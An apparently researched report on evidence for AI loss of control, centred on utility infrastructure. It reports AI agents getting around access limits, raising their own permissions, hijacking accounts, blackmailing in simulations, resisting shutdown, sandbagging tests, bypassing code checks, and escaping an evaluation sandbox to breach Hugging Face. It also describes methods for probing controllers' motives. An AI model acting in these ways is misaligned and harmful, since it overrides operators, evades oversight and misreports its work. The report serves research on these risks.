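*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check on the evidence. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues graded each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

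| Property | Rating |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, reward hacking, goal misgeneralization, self-preservation, agency, persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers) | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | Weakly implausible |

"Reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming that a system learns from its rewards. "Weakly plausible" means that the supporting evidence has significant flaws, not that the risk is unlikely. Autonomous replication, which would help a system persist, got its rating because the only two studies had opposing results.

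The ratings cover models released up to mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about the much more capable agents of late 2026. They also can't be combined into an overall probability, because nobody has established how the properties interact.

### Incidents in deployed agents

Laboratory studies do not establish what agents do in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, April 2026) reports a search for real cases of scheming, which the researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They examined conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X, as screenshots or links, between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

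Search terms matched about 3.4 million posts. A cheap language model discarded most of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence. To be included, a post needed at least a 5, which meant that it contained a transcript or screenshot and that an ordinary error was a less plausible explanation than scheming or a related behavior. That left 895 posts, and after merging duplicates the researchers counted 698 incidents.

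| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the incidents barely met the threshold for inclusion. An incident could count if it showed only misalignment or only concealment, so the study's 698 incidents were not all cases of scheming. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 of the posts. The model agreed with their consensus slightly more than they agreed with each other. This suggests the scoring was consistent, but it doesn't show that the people or the model could tell a scheme from a mistake.

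In the top-scoring incident, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

Several lesser incidents bear more directly on infrastructure, because the agents got around limits on their access:

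- An agent that could not delete certain files recognized the block and found another way to delete them.
- An agent whose operator had revoked its access to a chat service took over another agent's account and kept posting.
- A Gemini agent that had permission only to plan reportedly started a second agent that had permission to make changes.

The second case is a small version of Carlsmith's fear that the grid controller would keep its influence after people try to remove it.

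The study recorded 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. The rise could mean that agents had become more inclined to misbehave, that more people were using them, or that users had become better at documenting problems. Nobody knows how many interactions went smoothly, so the incident rate can't be calculated.

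Later figures leave the trend unclear. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that the same team's observatory had logged more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's number. But July's count was close to the 319 in the study's last month, so June's was probably well below the level of early March. Eastern Eye (2026) put the total for 2026 at more than 1,600 by late August and noted that most reports came from software developers. The team believes the observatory misses many cases, because it only picks up incidents that someone notices and chooses to post about.

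**Strategy or error.** Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe harms are hard to attribute to strategy. One coding tool, told to clear a cache, erased a user's entire drive. They say the tool misinterpreted the instruction, which would make this an accident. They also list the 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, but concede that limited ability could explain it just as well as misalignment. In a third case, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 to a stranger who had manipulated it, which was at least partly an attack on an AI system. Anyone who used the study's list of harms to measure misalignment would therefore also be counting harms from other pathways.

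The agents' own explanations are weak evidence of why they acted. In some incidents, the main evidence of a scheme is the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, which doesn't always reflect what produced the action. Other reports include a confession, such as that of an agent that invented trading results and later said it did so "to sound authoritative". A language model will readily supply a motive when a user demands one, so such statements deserve less weight than the actions.

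In the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe, no agent controlled physical infrastructure such as pumps, breakers or valves. The agents worked mostly with code, data and online accounts, where backups often limit the damage. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes several incidents from the summer of 2026, including the Hugging Face intrusion, in which advanced models took unauthorized actions against real systems. The institute rated these incidents Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which sets out the scale, uses that level for isolated incidents in live use or for several research findings that point to the same problem.

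The lack of a physical case is only weakly reassuring. Few utilities are known to let AI agents control equipment, so there would be few cases or none even if agents were very prone to this behavior. Utility employees may also be unable to post control-room records on X. The evidence could change quickly once agents control physical equipment, a shift that Shaffer Shane and colleagues call a key threshold.

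### Goals or unreliable software

People who think ordinary training already produces misaligned agents can point out that nobody set up these incidents as tests. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and many of the agents finished tasks, or tried to, in ways their users had forbidden. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that coding assistants repeatedly sent code to live systems against explicit instructions. They suggest that training may have given these assistants an implicit goal of producing code, and that any specialist model might acquire a similar goal. By the same logic, a model trained to restore power might keep switching lines back on after an engineer told it to stop.

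Skeptics reply that "goal" overstates what is happening when software loses track of its instructions. An assistant that sends code to a live system may have missed an instruction from much earlier in a long conversation. Critics have also objected that some experiments on scheming invite the model to play an evil AI. Uuk and colleagues share part of this doubt. Even for strategic deception, which had the most evidence of the eight properties, they could not say whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. Their sample favored influential studies, so it probably overrepresented striking results, yet the ratings were still weak.

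Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether unwanted behavior comes from a system's objectives or from its other flaws. But some incidents are hard to explain as forgetfulness. In one, OpenAI's Codex noted in its written reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. Written reasoning can mislead, but Codex did change its permissions, and it could not have finished the job without doing so.

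There is fairly good evidence that some deployed agents use forbidden methods to complete the tasks people give them. This behavior counts as misalignment, and it could black out a district if the agent had access to circuit breakers. There is much weaker evidence that agents have lasting goals of their own that they would defend against correction across many situations. A catastrophe would probably require such goals.

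Stronger evidence may be slow to come. Uuk and colleagues point out that the most dangerous properties may be impossible to test realistically, because no responsible researcher would let an agent try to seize a working grid. They therefore argue that weak evidence is a reason to invest in better tests and monitoring rather than to dismiss the risk.

The two views lead to different predictions. If the incidents come from poor comprehension, they should become rarer as models get better at following complicated instructions. If they come from what training rewards, better models may make fewer careless deletions but keep finding ways around restrictions that prevent them from finishing a task. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend tracking whether the share of incidents that look strategic rises as models improve.

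## Testing whether an AI controller's misbehavior is goal-directed

Incident records may take years to show whether agents' misbehavior comes from poor comprehension or from goals. Engineers can find out sooner in a simulator, by putting an AI controller in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail, and seeing whether it still misbehaves. They are looking for goal-directed misbehavior, which adapts to keep achieving some outcome when circumstances change.

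The cause of the misbehavior determines which remedy will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who study models' motives, gives the example of a model that deletes its monitoring code. If the model did this out of confusion, perhaps while trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter.

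### Why one transcript is not enough

Suppose a simulated water-pressure controller writes, "The operators must not find out until the tank is full," and then breaks a pressure limit. Researchers can produce transcripts like this fairly easily, so it is less damning than it looks. For *Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models* (2025), Panpatil, Dingeto and Park wrote ten scenarios that cast a model in a high-stakes role and gradually increased the pressure on it. In one, the model was guarding humanity's digital records and would lose them all if it admitted to breaking a rule. The scenarios produced what the researchers considered misaligned behavior in 38 of 50 attempts across five models. This shows that models will deceive when a story leads them to, but it is little evidence of what they would do during routine operation.

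Alarming behavior can have an innocent cause even when nobody has written a story to provoke it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which researchers found such a cause. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results when the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic. It had apparently treated the claims as a prompt injection, which it was trained to ignore. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and disobeyed after that tool stopped working properly. It complied once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed.

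The essay collected these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behavior is innocent. Some of the explanations also aren't very reassuring. For example, Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive steps that users would not have endorsed, apparently because its drive to finish their tasks outweighed its concern about risk. A controller with the same drive might exceed a pressure limit to fill a tank, which would be misalignment.

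### Four explanations and six changes

Suppose engineers simulate a town's water supply. A pumping station stands partway up a hill, with a tank at the top and old streets at the bottom, where the pressure is highest. An AI controller runs the pumps overnight. It must keep the pressure below 80 pounds per square inch, because the old pipes may burst above that, and it scores higher if the tank is full by morning. On 30 of 100 simulated nights, the pressure in the lowest street goes over the limit.

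There are at least four possible explanations:

- Confusion: the controller misunderstands the rule or the plant. For example, it may think that the limit applies only at the pump.
- Role-play: the controller acts out a part that the scenario suggests, such as a machine that defies its operators.
- Obedience: the controller follows another instruction, such as a line in its prompt about filling the tank "at all costs".
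- A persistent goal: the controller is trying to fill the tank and treats the limit as an obstacle.

The violations would be accidents if the controller was confused or was following instructions that its operators had written carelessly, and misalignment if it was pursuing a persistent goal. Role-play is harder to classify because a real control room might contain the same cues as the test scenario.

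To tell the explanations apart, the engineers rerun the 100 nights with one change at a time:

1. Clarify the rule. They tell the controller that the limit applies in every street and takes priority over filling the tank.
2. Remove the incentive. They stop rewarding a full tank and leave everything else alone.
3. Supply the missing information. They give the controller a pressure reading from the lowest street.
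4. Offer a safe alternative. They add a small pump that can nearly fill the tank by morning without breaking the limit.
5. Block the first route. They lock the main pump below the setting that causes the violations, and watch for other ways of raising the pressure.
6. Check that the controller can do the task. They ask it to predict the pressure in the lowest street at various pump settings.

| Change | Confusion | Role-play | Obedience | Persistent goal |
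|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the rule | Violations nearly stop | They may continue if the story calls for defiance | They stop if the rule clearly outranks the other instruction | They continue, perhaps better hidden |
| Remove the incentive | Little change | Little change | Little change while the instruction remains | Violations nearly stop |
| Supply the information | Violations nearly stop | Little change | Little change | Little change |
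| Offer an alternative | Little change | Depends on the story | Violations fall if the alternative satisfies the instruction | Violations fall if the alternative serves the goal almost as well |
| Block the first route | Violations nearly stop | Depends on the story | Depends on how far the instruction goes | The controller finds another route |
| Check ability | It often fails | It passes | It passes | It passes |

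Role-play and obedience can look much like a persistent goal, so the engineers need two further checks. They can rewrite the scenario in dull language, without hints of a conflict between people and machines, and delete the phrase "at all costs". If the violations stop after either change, the controller probably had no goal of its own.

The predictions for confusion also assume that the controller misunderstands where the limit applies. A controller that correctly identifies where it applies but mistakenly treats a full tank as more important would behave differently. It would stop when the reward disappeared, and it might openly use another pump if the engineers locked the main one, since it would treat that as allowed. Clarifying the rule is the best way to detect this kind of confusion.

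Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause whose effect appears only after other causes are removed. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. Company files showed that the main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and the model disclosed its concerns in 65 percent of runs. Removing the ethical content cut this rate to 35 percent, but it fell to about 3 percent only when the researchers removed several reasons for disclosure together. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate after they had removed some of the other reasons. The water engineers should therefore test combinations of changes after testing each change alone.

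### Thirty violations in 100 runs

The table gives two invented sets of results. Except in the last row, the numbers are nights with a violation out of 100.

| Runs | Results that point to confusion | Results that point to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 |
| Rule clarified | 3 | 26 |
| Incentive removed | 28 | 2 |
| Reading from the lowest street supplied | 2 | 29 |
| Small pump offered | 27 | 8 |
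| Main pump locked | 1 | 21, all by another route |
| Correct pressure predictions | 58 | 98 |

With 30 violations in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 22 and 40 percent, so a small change, such as a drop to 28 or 26, may be due to chance.

In the confusion column, the controller breaks the limit even when it gains nothing, and it stops once it receives the relevant pressure reading. In the goal column, it understands the plant and the rule, and it breaks the limit when that helps fill the tank. When the engineers lock the main pump, it raises the pressure with a backup pump that the lock doesn't cover.

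Before the runs, the engineers should write down the predictions they will use to calculate a likelihood ratio, so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. Suppose they start with a 10 percent chance that the controller has a goal and a 90 percent chance that it is confused, or odds of 1 to 9. They decide that 15 or more violations after they clarify the rule will count as persistence. They put the chance of persistence at 60 percent if the controller has a goal, since it might still obey a direct order, and at 5 percent if it is confused, since it might misread the new wording too.

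likelihood ratio = 0.60 / 0.05 = 12

The 26 violations raise the odds that the controller had a goal from 1:9 to 12:9, or about 57 percent. The engineers also gave removing the incentive an 80 percent chance of bringing violations below 10 if the controller had a goal, and a 10 percent chance if it was confused, a ratio of 8. The second result therefore raises the odds to 96:9, or about 91 percent. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, under each explanation, one result doesn't make the other more likely. That assumption would fail if the controller had misunderstood its priorities and also misread the clarification.

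The results in the confusion column are less decisive at first. The engineers had estimated a 40 percent chance of fewer than 15 violations after clarifying the rule if the controller had a goal, and a 95 percent chance if it was confused. The ratio is about 0.42, which lowers the probability of a goal only from 10 to 4.5 percent. Good behavior after a clear order is fairly weak evidence against a goal because a controller with a goal might also obey. The result from removing the incentive, with a ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.9, lowers the probability further to about 1 percent.

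Treating the 100 nights as independent coin tosses would give a much more extreme but meaningless ratio, because the main doubt is whether the engineers have described confusion correctly. A controller that misread the clarified rule would misread it every night, however many nights they ran. If the nights were treated as independent, and a goal implied a 25 percent chance of a violation each night and confusion a 5 percent chance, 26 violations would favor a goal by about 38 billion to one.

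These ratios compare only two explanations for the misbehavior, a goal and confusion. The engineers still have to rule out role-play and obedience before they conclude that the controller has a goal. Even then, they will have shown only that it aims for a full tank in this plant, and it might never seek control over anything beyond the pumps.

### The available simulators

The tools for such an experiment largely exist, but no published experiment from 2026 appears to have tested an AI controller's motives in simulated infrastructure in this way. Existing work mostly measures whether agents can do a job or withstand an attack.

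Grid2Op is a simulated power grid in which AI agents have competed for several years. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that attracted 100 participants. Every five simulated minutes, an agent could disconnect or reconnect lines, rearrange substations or change the output of power plants. Lines disconnected automatically if they were overloaded for too long, and an automated opponent disconnected others. The scenario ended as soon as any demand went unmet.

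The agent could also send alarms to a simulated human operator. Each alarm used up some of the operator's attention, which recovered slowly. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a failure. Researchers could use this setup to study motives, for example by testing whether an agent sends fewer alarms if the operator responds to them by overruling it.

But these agents learned from a score and had no written instructions to misunderstand. They also saw the complete state of the grid, and the simulator checked each action against its rules. To test whether misbehavior is goal-directed, researchers would have to add written instructions, incomplete information and a rule the agent can break.

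The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker testbed is closer to what the experiment needs. *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced the testbed, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to evaluate LLMs and AI agents in power systems and OT. One of its two main methods, configuration transfer, lets users change one or more components, such as the prompt, tools or environment, and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. The other, limit discovery, makes a task harder until the model fails.

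Stormbreaker builds on Mjölnir, a testbed that the US Department of Energy launched in April for AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management, according to the department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Limit discovery could serve as the ability check, and configuration transfer could cover the other five changes. But the department describes Stormbreaker as a way to learn how well agents perform, where they break down and how attackers might use them, and doesn't mention motives. An agent that breaks a limit through confusion and one that breaks it to raise its score could both appear as failures. To tell them apart, researchers would need to build scenarios where breaking a rule raises the agent's score.

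Xia's simulated power feeder also keeps the true grid separate from the operator's picture of it, so researchers know exactly when an agent has wrong information. Xia used this to study false evidence and did not vary the agents' incentives. The simulated nuclear control room in *NRT-Bench* has written roles and levels of authority, but its experiments tested whether an attacker could persuade the agents. The framework that Rojas and colleagues propose for evaluating grid agents covers usefulness, correctness, faithfulness, safe failure and cost, but has no measure of why an agent broke a limit.

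### Blackmail in a simulated company

Experiments on AI motives mainly use simulated offices and coding tasks. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes the best-known one, Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which used a simulated company email system. A model might discover that the company planned to replace it with another AI agent that had different goals, or that the company was changing its strategy. It might also find compromising information about an employee who stood in its way. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail.

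In the most extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature. Models often let the executive die by not reporting the emergency. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's researchers themselves called this scenario "highly improbable".

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) also reports that varying the threat and the strategies available to the model substantially changed how often it misbehaved and in what way. A model with a goal would respond to such changes, but so would one following cues in the story.

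Later experiments tried to separate these explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work by Hopman and colleagues, who found that blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 percent when they removed an instruction to analyze its situation and what it implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it resorted to blackmail.

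The instruction therefore accounts for most of the blackmail in that setup, though no one had told the model to blackmail people. It does not explain the remaining 18 percent, a rate that would be intolerable in a control room whatever its cause.

### Shutdown tests with clearer instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of math problems. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reanalyzes the behavior in a similar environment, changing the instructions step by step and running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

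| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning in the middle of the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that allowing a shutdown outranks everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 percent covers only runs in which the model immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. The researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 percent. Often it tried to submit its answers early or save its work. In the second condition, it sometimes tried to disable or rename the shutdown script.

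The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Even with no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. Palisade's follow-up found that clarifying the prompt reduced resistance without eliminating it. DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's.

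The DeepMind team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive did, and considered the results evidence of accident risk more than of misalignment. That explanation fits a model that can't tell which of two orders takes priority, but it fits less well when a model disables the shutdown script despite an explicit order to allow the shutdown.

In the discussion below the post, one critic argued that the models may well recognize that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their task, but give more weight to explicit orders. Developers can't write an order against every harmful action that might help with a task, and the critic expects this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as training involves longer tasks. One of the investigators replied that the results fit a narrow motive, in which the model resists shutdown only because it would stop the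 current task, and don't show a general tendency toward self-preservation. The critic answered that the narrow motive is the worry, because it applies to so many tasks.

The two sides largely agree about what happened, and the critic's point matters more for infrastructure than for math problems. Gemini always complied with shutdown once it had finished its task, but a controller that keeps a grid running never finishes. If it is motivated only to complete its task, it could have reason to resist every shutdown unless it has clear instructions to allow it.

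A clarification had a similar effect on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya (2026) gave models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that any model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 percent or lower in 60.5 percent of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6 percent. R1's reasoning suggested that it had read the document as a request for a low score. When the researchers made the user's intent clearer, the rates fell to 4.2 percent for R1 and zero for o3. The evidence that the low scores came from a misunderstanding is stronger for R1 than for o3, because outsiders can't read o3's full reasoning.

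### Newer results

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini are old models, and some newer results suggest more strongly that misbehavior is goal-directed. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates troubling behavior in six environments, found that frontier models cheated strategically on their tasks, while weaker models did not.

One of its case studies closely resembles the water experiment. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software and then submit a file, but the check blocked the file because the software already contained many errors. In 13 percent of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors. This happened steadily less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggests that the model was avoiding the work. When they asked it for an outside opinion about the same situation, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it probably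 hadn't misunderstood the task.

The researchers then checked whether the model would hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after honest work. They found a tendency toward laziness but no substantial evidence that the model knew it was acting against the user's wishes. They reserve "misalignment" for knowing violations, so they did not apply the word here. Without that requirement, the shortcut could count as misalignment even though the model showed no sign of hiding it.

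*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 600,000 runs of 23 models in 11 environments. The researchers switched 12 factors on and off at random. Six, such as a threat to the model's continued operation or a conflict with its operators' aims, were strategic, meaning they would matter to a system pursuing its own goals. The other six, such as the date or an explicit instruction to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, did not change what the model stood to gain.

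Strategic factors explained about half of the changes in behavior overall, and between 30 and 70 percent for many individual models. A conflict of goals multiplied the rate of forbidden actions by roughly 1.5, for example from 2 to 3 percent. More capable models seemed somewhat more sensitive to such conflicts, but strategic factors as a whole did not become more important with capability.

UK AISI concludes that the alarming cases in earlier tests partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations. This is better evidence than any transcript, but the share of one half depends on which factors the researchers chose. They also can't say whether a conflict gives the model a reason to act or only draws attention to an opportunity.

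The reasons are just as uncertain for "peer preservation", in which models act to prevent the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at the University of California saw more of this behavior when models knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents, and the article also suggested that models might be imitating how people protect those they care about. Either explanation would lead a model to protect its peers, so recording more cases would not help distinguish them. It might help to change one detail of the scenario, such as replacing the other model with an ordinary program whose shutdown harms no one.

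### "Lessons from a Chimp" and the replies

The strongest criticism of experiments on scheming came from within the same institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares these experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to converse. After recording Nim's sessions and counting the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

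Summerfield and colleagues criticize researchers for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, not defining what would count as scheming, and describing their results in exaggerated language. They illustrate the first criticism with a famous story in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker online and lied about being blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing for the model.

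To illustrate the lack of controls, critics imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If it wavered between the two, this wouldn't raise fears of human extinction. A model told both to finish its math problems and to shut down faces the same sort of contradiction, but its wavering sounds sinister. The critics also object to saying that a model "pretends" or is "willing" to do harm, because a model can play many parts, just as an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may not be violent offstage.

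Critics of the blackmail study point out that, according to its supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put the model under strong pressure. A harmful choice is hard to interpret when the model has no safe alternative, so the water experiment includes one as one of its six changes.

Summerfield and colleagues agree that a single example can illustrate a worst case, but they compare a lone incident to a tennis player wrongly calling one serve out. Only a pattern of such calls could show whether the player is cheating. To the objection that the danger is so great that even weak evidence should count, they reply that people invite groupthink unless they judge evidence the same way whatever is at stake. A utility can still act on a small probability, so its managers can doubt that a controller has a hidden goal and yet decide not to connect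 it to the breakers.

A third objection is that AI improves much faster than chimpanzees do. The critics accept this, and admit that demanding every possible control could delay a result until it no longer matters. But they think researchers have favored speed too much.

Outside researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* agreed that scheming evaluations have limitations but still considered them useful for finding areas that need closer study. One of them was preparing a review of 445 AI evaluations of many kinds, which found that papers often fail to define their concepts and claim more than their evidence supports. These problems are therefore not limited to research on scheming.

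The institute's 600,000 runs probably best meet the demand for controls, since they vary incentives and instructions separately. The results support both the critics' view that wording matters a great deal and the suspicion that models respond to strategic incentives. The critics' standards apply to reassuring results too. As DeepMind's researchers acknowledge, perfect compliance with one set of instructions in one shutdown test doesn't establish that models have no goal of self-preservation.

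### Models that recognize a test

A simulated plant can show how a controller would behave in a real one only if the controller treats both the same way. It might behave better when it suspects a test, for example by respecting the pressure limit that it would exceed in a real water system.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In DeepMind's first shutdown condition, 33 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures to comply included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. An advance instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the number of failures, but 89 percent of those that remained included this speculation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a more extreme pattern, in which Gemini models sometimes recognized a test for a particular misdeed and then committed it on purpose. The essay also reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats in puzzle environments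 but mostly stops when its opponent is a human.

AI agents can recognize a test from small details. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), a study of AI agents running a simulated life-support system, found that placeholder names for the occupants were among the cues that agents used to identify the test. The researchers replaced them with the names of four real astronauts. A water simulation might need realistic street names, a history of false alarms and a few broken sensors. Engineers can also vary how realistic the simulation is. If the violation rate changes as the simulated plant becomes more realistic, the original 30 in 100 is a poor guide to a real plant.

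Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what researchers are measuring. Only the second can easily tailor its behavior to the test. In the investor email experiment, Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that it might be in a test, but it behaved almost identically whether or not it said so. This is mildly reassuring, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

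### Stated reasons and real causes

A model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted as it did. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The hint often changed the answer, but the written reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. Summerfield and colleagues don't conclude that the models were hiding something, since the reasoning may never have been a full record of how the models reached an answer.

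A model's explanation can also overstate or understate the importance of a real cause. Kimi K2.5 cited many motives for disclosing the surveillance, and ethics was not the one it cited most often, yet removing the ethical content had the largest effect of any single change. The disclosure rate also depended on who received the email. It was 88 percent for the company's board, 23 percent for a regulator, and 11 percent for landlords, which would be odd if the model's only concern were the victims of surveillance.

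The water engineers can still get useful hypotheses from what their controller writes. If it mentions "the limit at the pump" on many nights, it may have misunderstood where the limit applies, and they should test this with a sensor in the lowest street. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that this approach depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. If future models don't, engineers could still change the rule or lock a pump, but they would have far less help in guessing what to change.

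## Finding the cause after an incident

Engineers can rerun a simulated incident hundreds of times, but investigators of a real one have a single event and whatever records survive. Officials and journalists often settle on an explanation before anyone has examined those records. This problem predates AI agents. Officials in Illinois blamed an attack for what was an ordinary pump failure, and engineers in Iran apparently took the damage from an attack to be routine breakdowns.

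### The water pump in Illinois

In November 2011, a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. A contractor found a login from a Russian internet address in the logs of the SCADA system. The state's fusion center, where police and intelligence agencies share information about threats, reported that hackers had stolen passwords from the district's software supplier and ruined the pump by switching the system on and off. The report leaked, and journalists described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

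Within two weeks, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI said they had found no evidence of an intrusion. The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system. He told Wired that he was on a family vacation in Russia that June when the district asked him to look at some data, so he connected remotely. His username appeared in the log beside the Russian address, but nobody called him before the fusion center sent out its report.

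The login also came five months before the pump failure. Even if a hacker had logged in, investigators would still have needed a record of the commands that damaged the pump. Mimlitz and the investigators concluded that the pump had failed for an electrical or mechanical reason. The agencies' public statement did not identify the faulty part, but that omission is not evidence of an attack.

### The moving cursor in Oldsmar

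The cause of the Oldsmar incident is harder to establish. On February 5, 2021, an operator at the Florida city's water treatment plant reported seeing the cursor move across his screen by itself. The set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that plants add in small amounts to control acidity, rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator changed it back at once. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that someone had broken in through remote-access software. He also said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change. Federal agencies repeated the account of an intrusion in an advisory that week.

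In 2023, Al Braithwaite, who was Oldsmar's city manager during the episode, called it a "non-event". He said the employee the public credited with stopping the attack had probably caused the change himself. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident.

The suspected intrusion at Oldsmar's water plant has been neither confirmed nor ruled out, and nobody has published a forensic report that would settle the question. According to a state advisory, the plant's computers shared one password for remote access. Even a complete login record might therefore not have shown who was connected. Anyone counting attacks on water systems should leave Oldsmar out or mark it as unresolved.

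### Centrifuges that seemed to wear out

Investigators can also mistake sabotage for an accident. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it.

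Centrifuges at Natanz often broke anyway, which helped to hide the Stuxnet attack. Kim Zetter reported in Wired that the plant would normally have replaced about 800 of its 8,700 centrifuges in a year. International inspectors then noticed workers replacing far more, later estimated at 1,000 to 2,000 within a few months. A bad batch of parts could also have caused that many failures. Researchers outside the plant found the cause by taking the malware's code apart after it had spread to other computers. It is still uncertain how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed.

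None of these cases involved AI, but the same problems would arise if they had. If an AI controller had been running the centrifuges on the same false readings, its logs would have shown it responding sensibly to a plant that appeared to be running normally.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the breach. The most natural guess then was misuse by an unknown attacker. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

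OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities and had meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also used a few accounts on other services and broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

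METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

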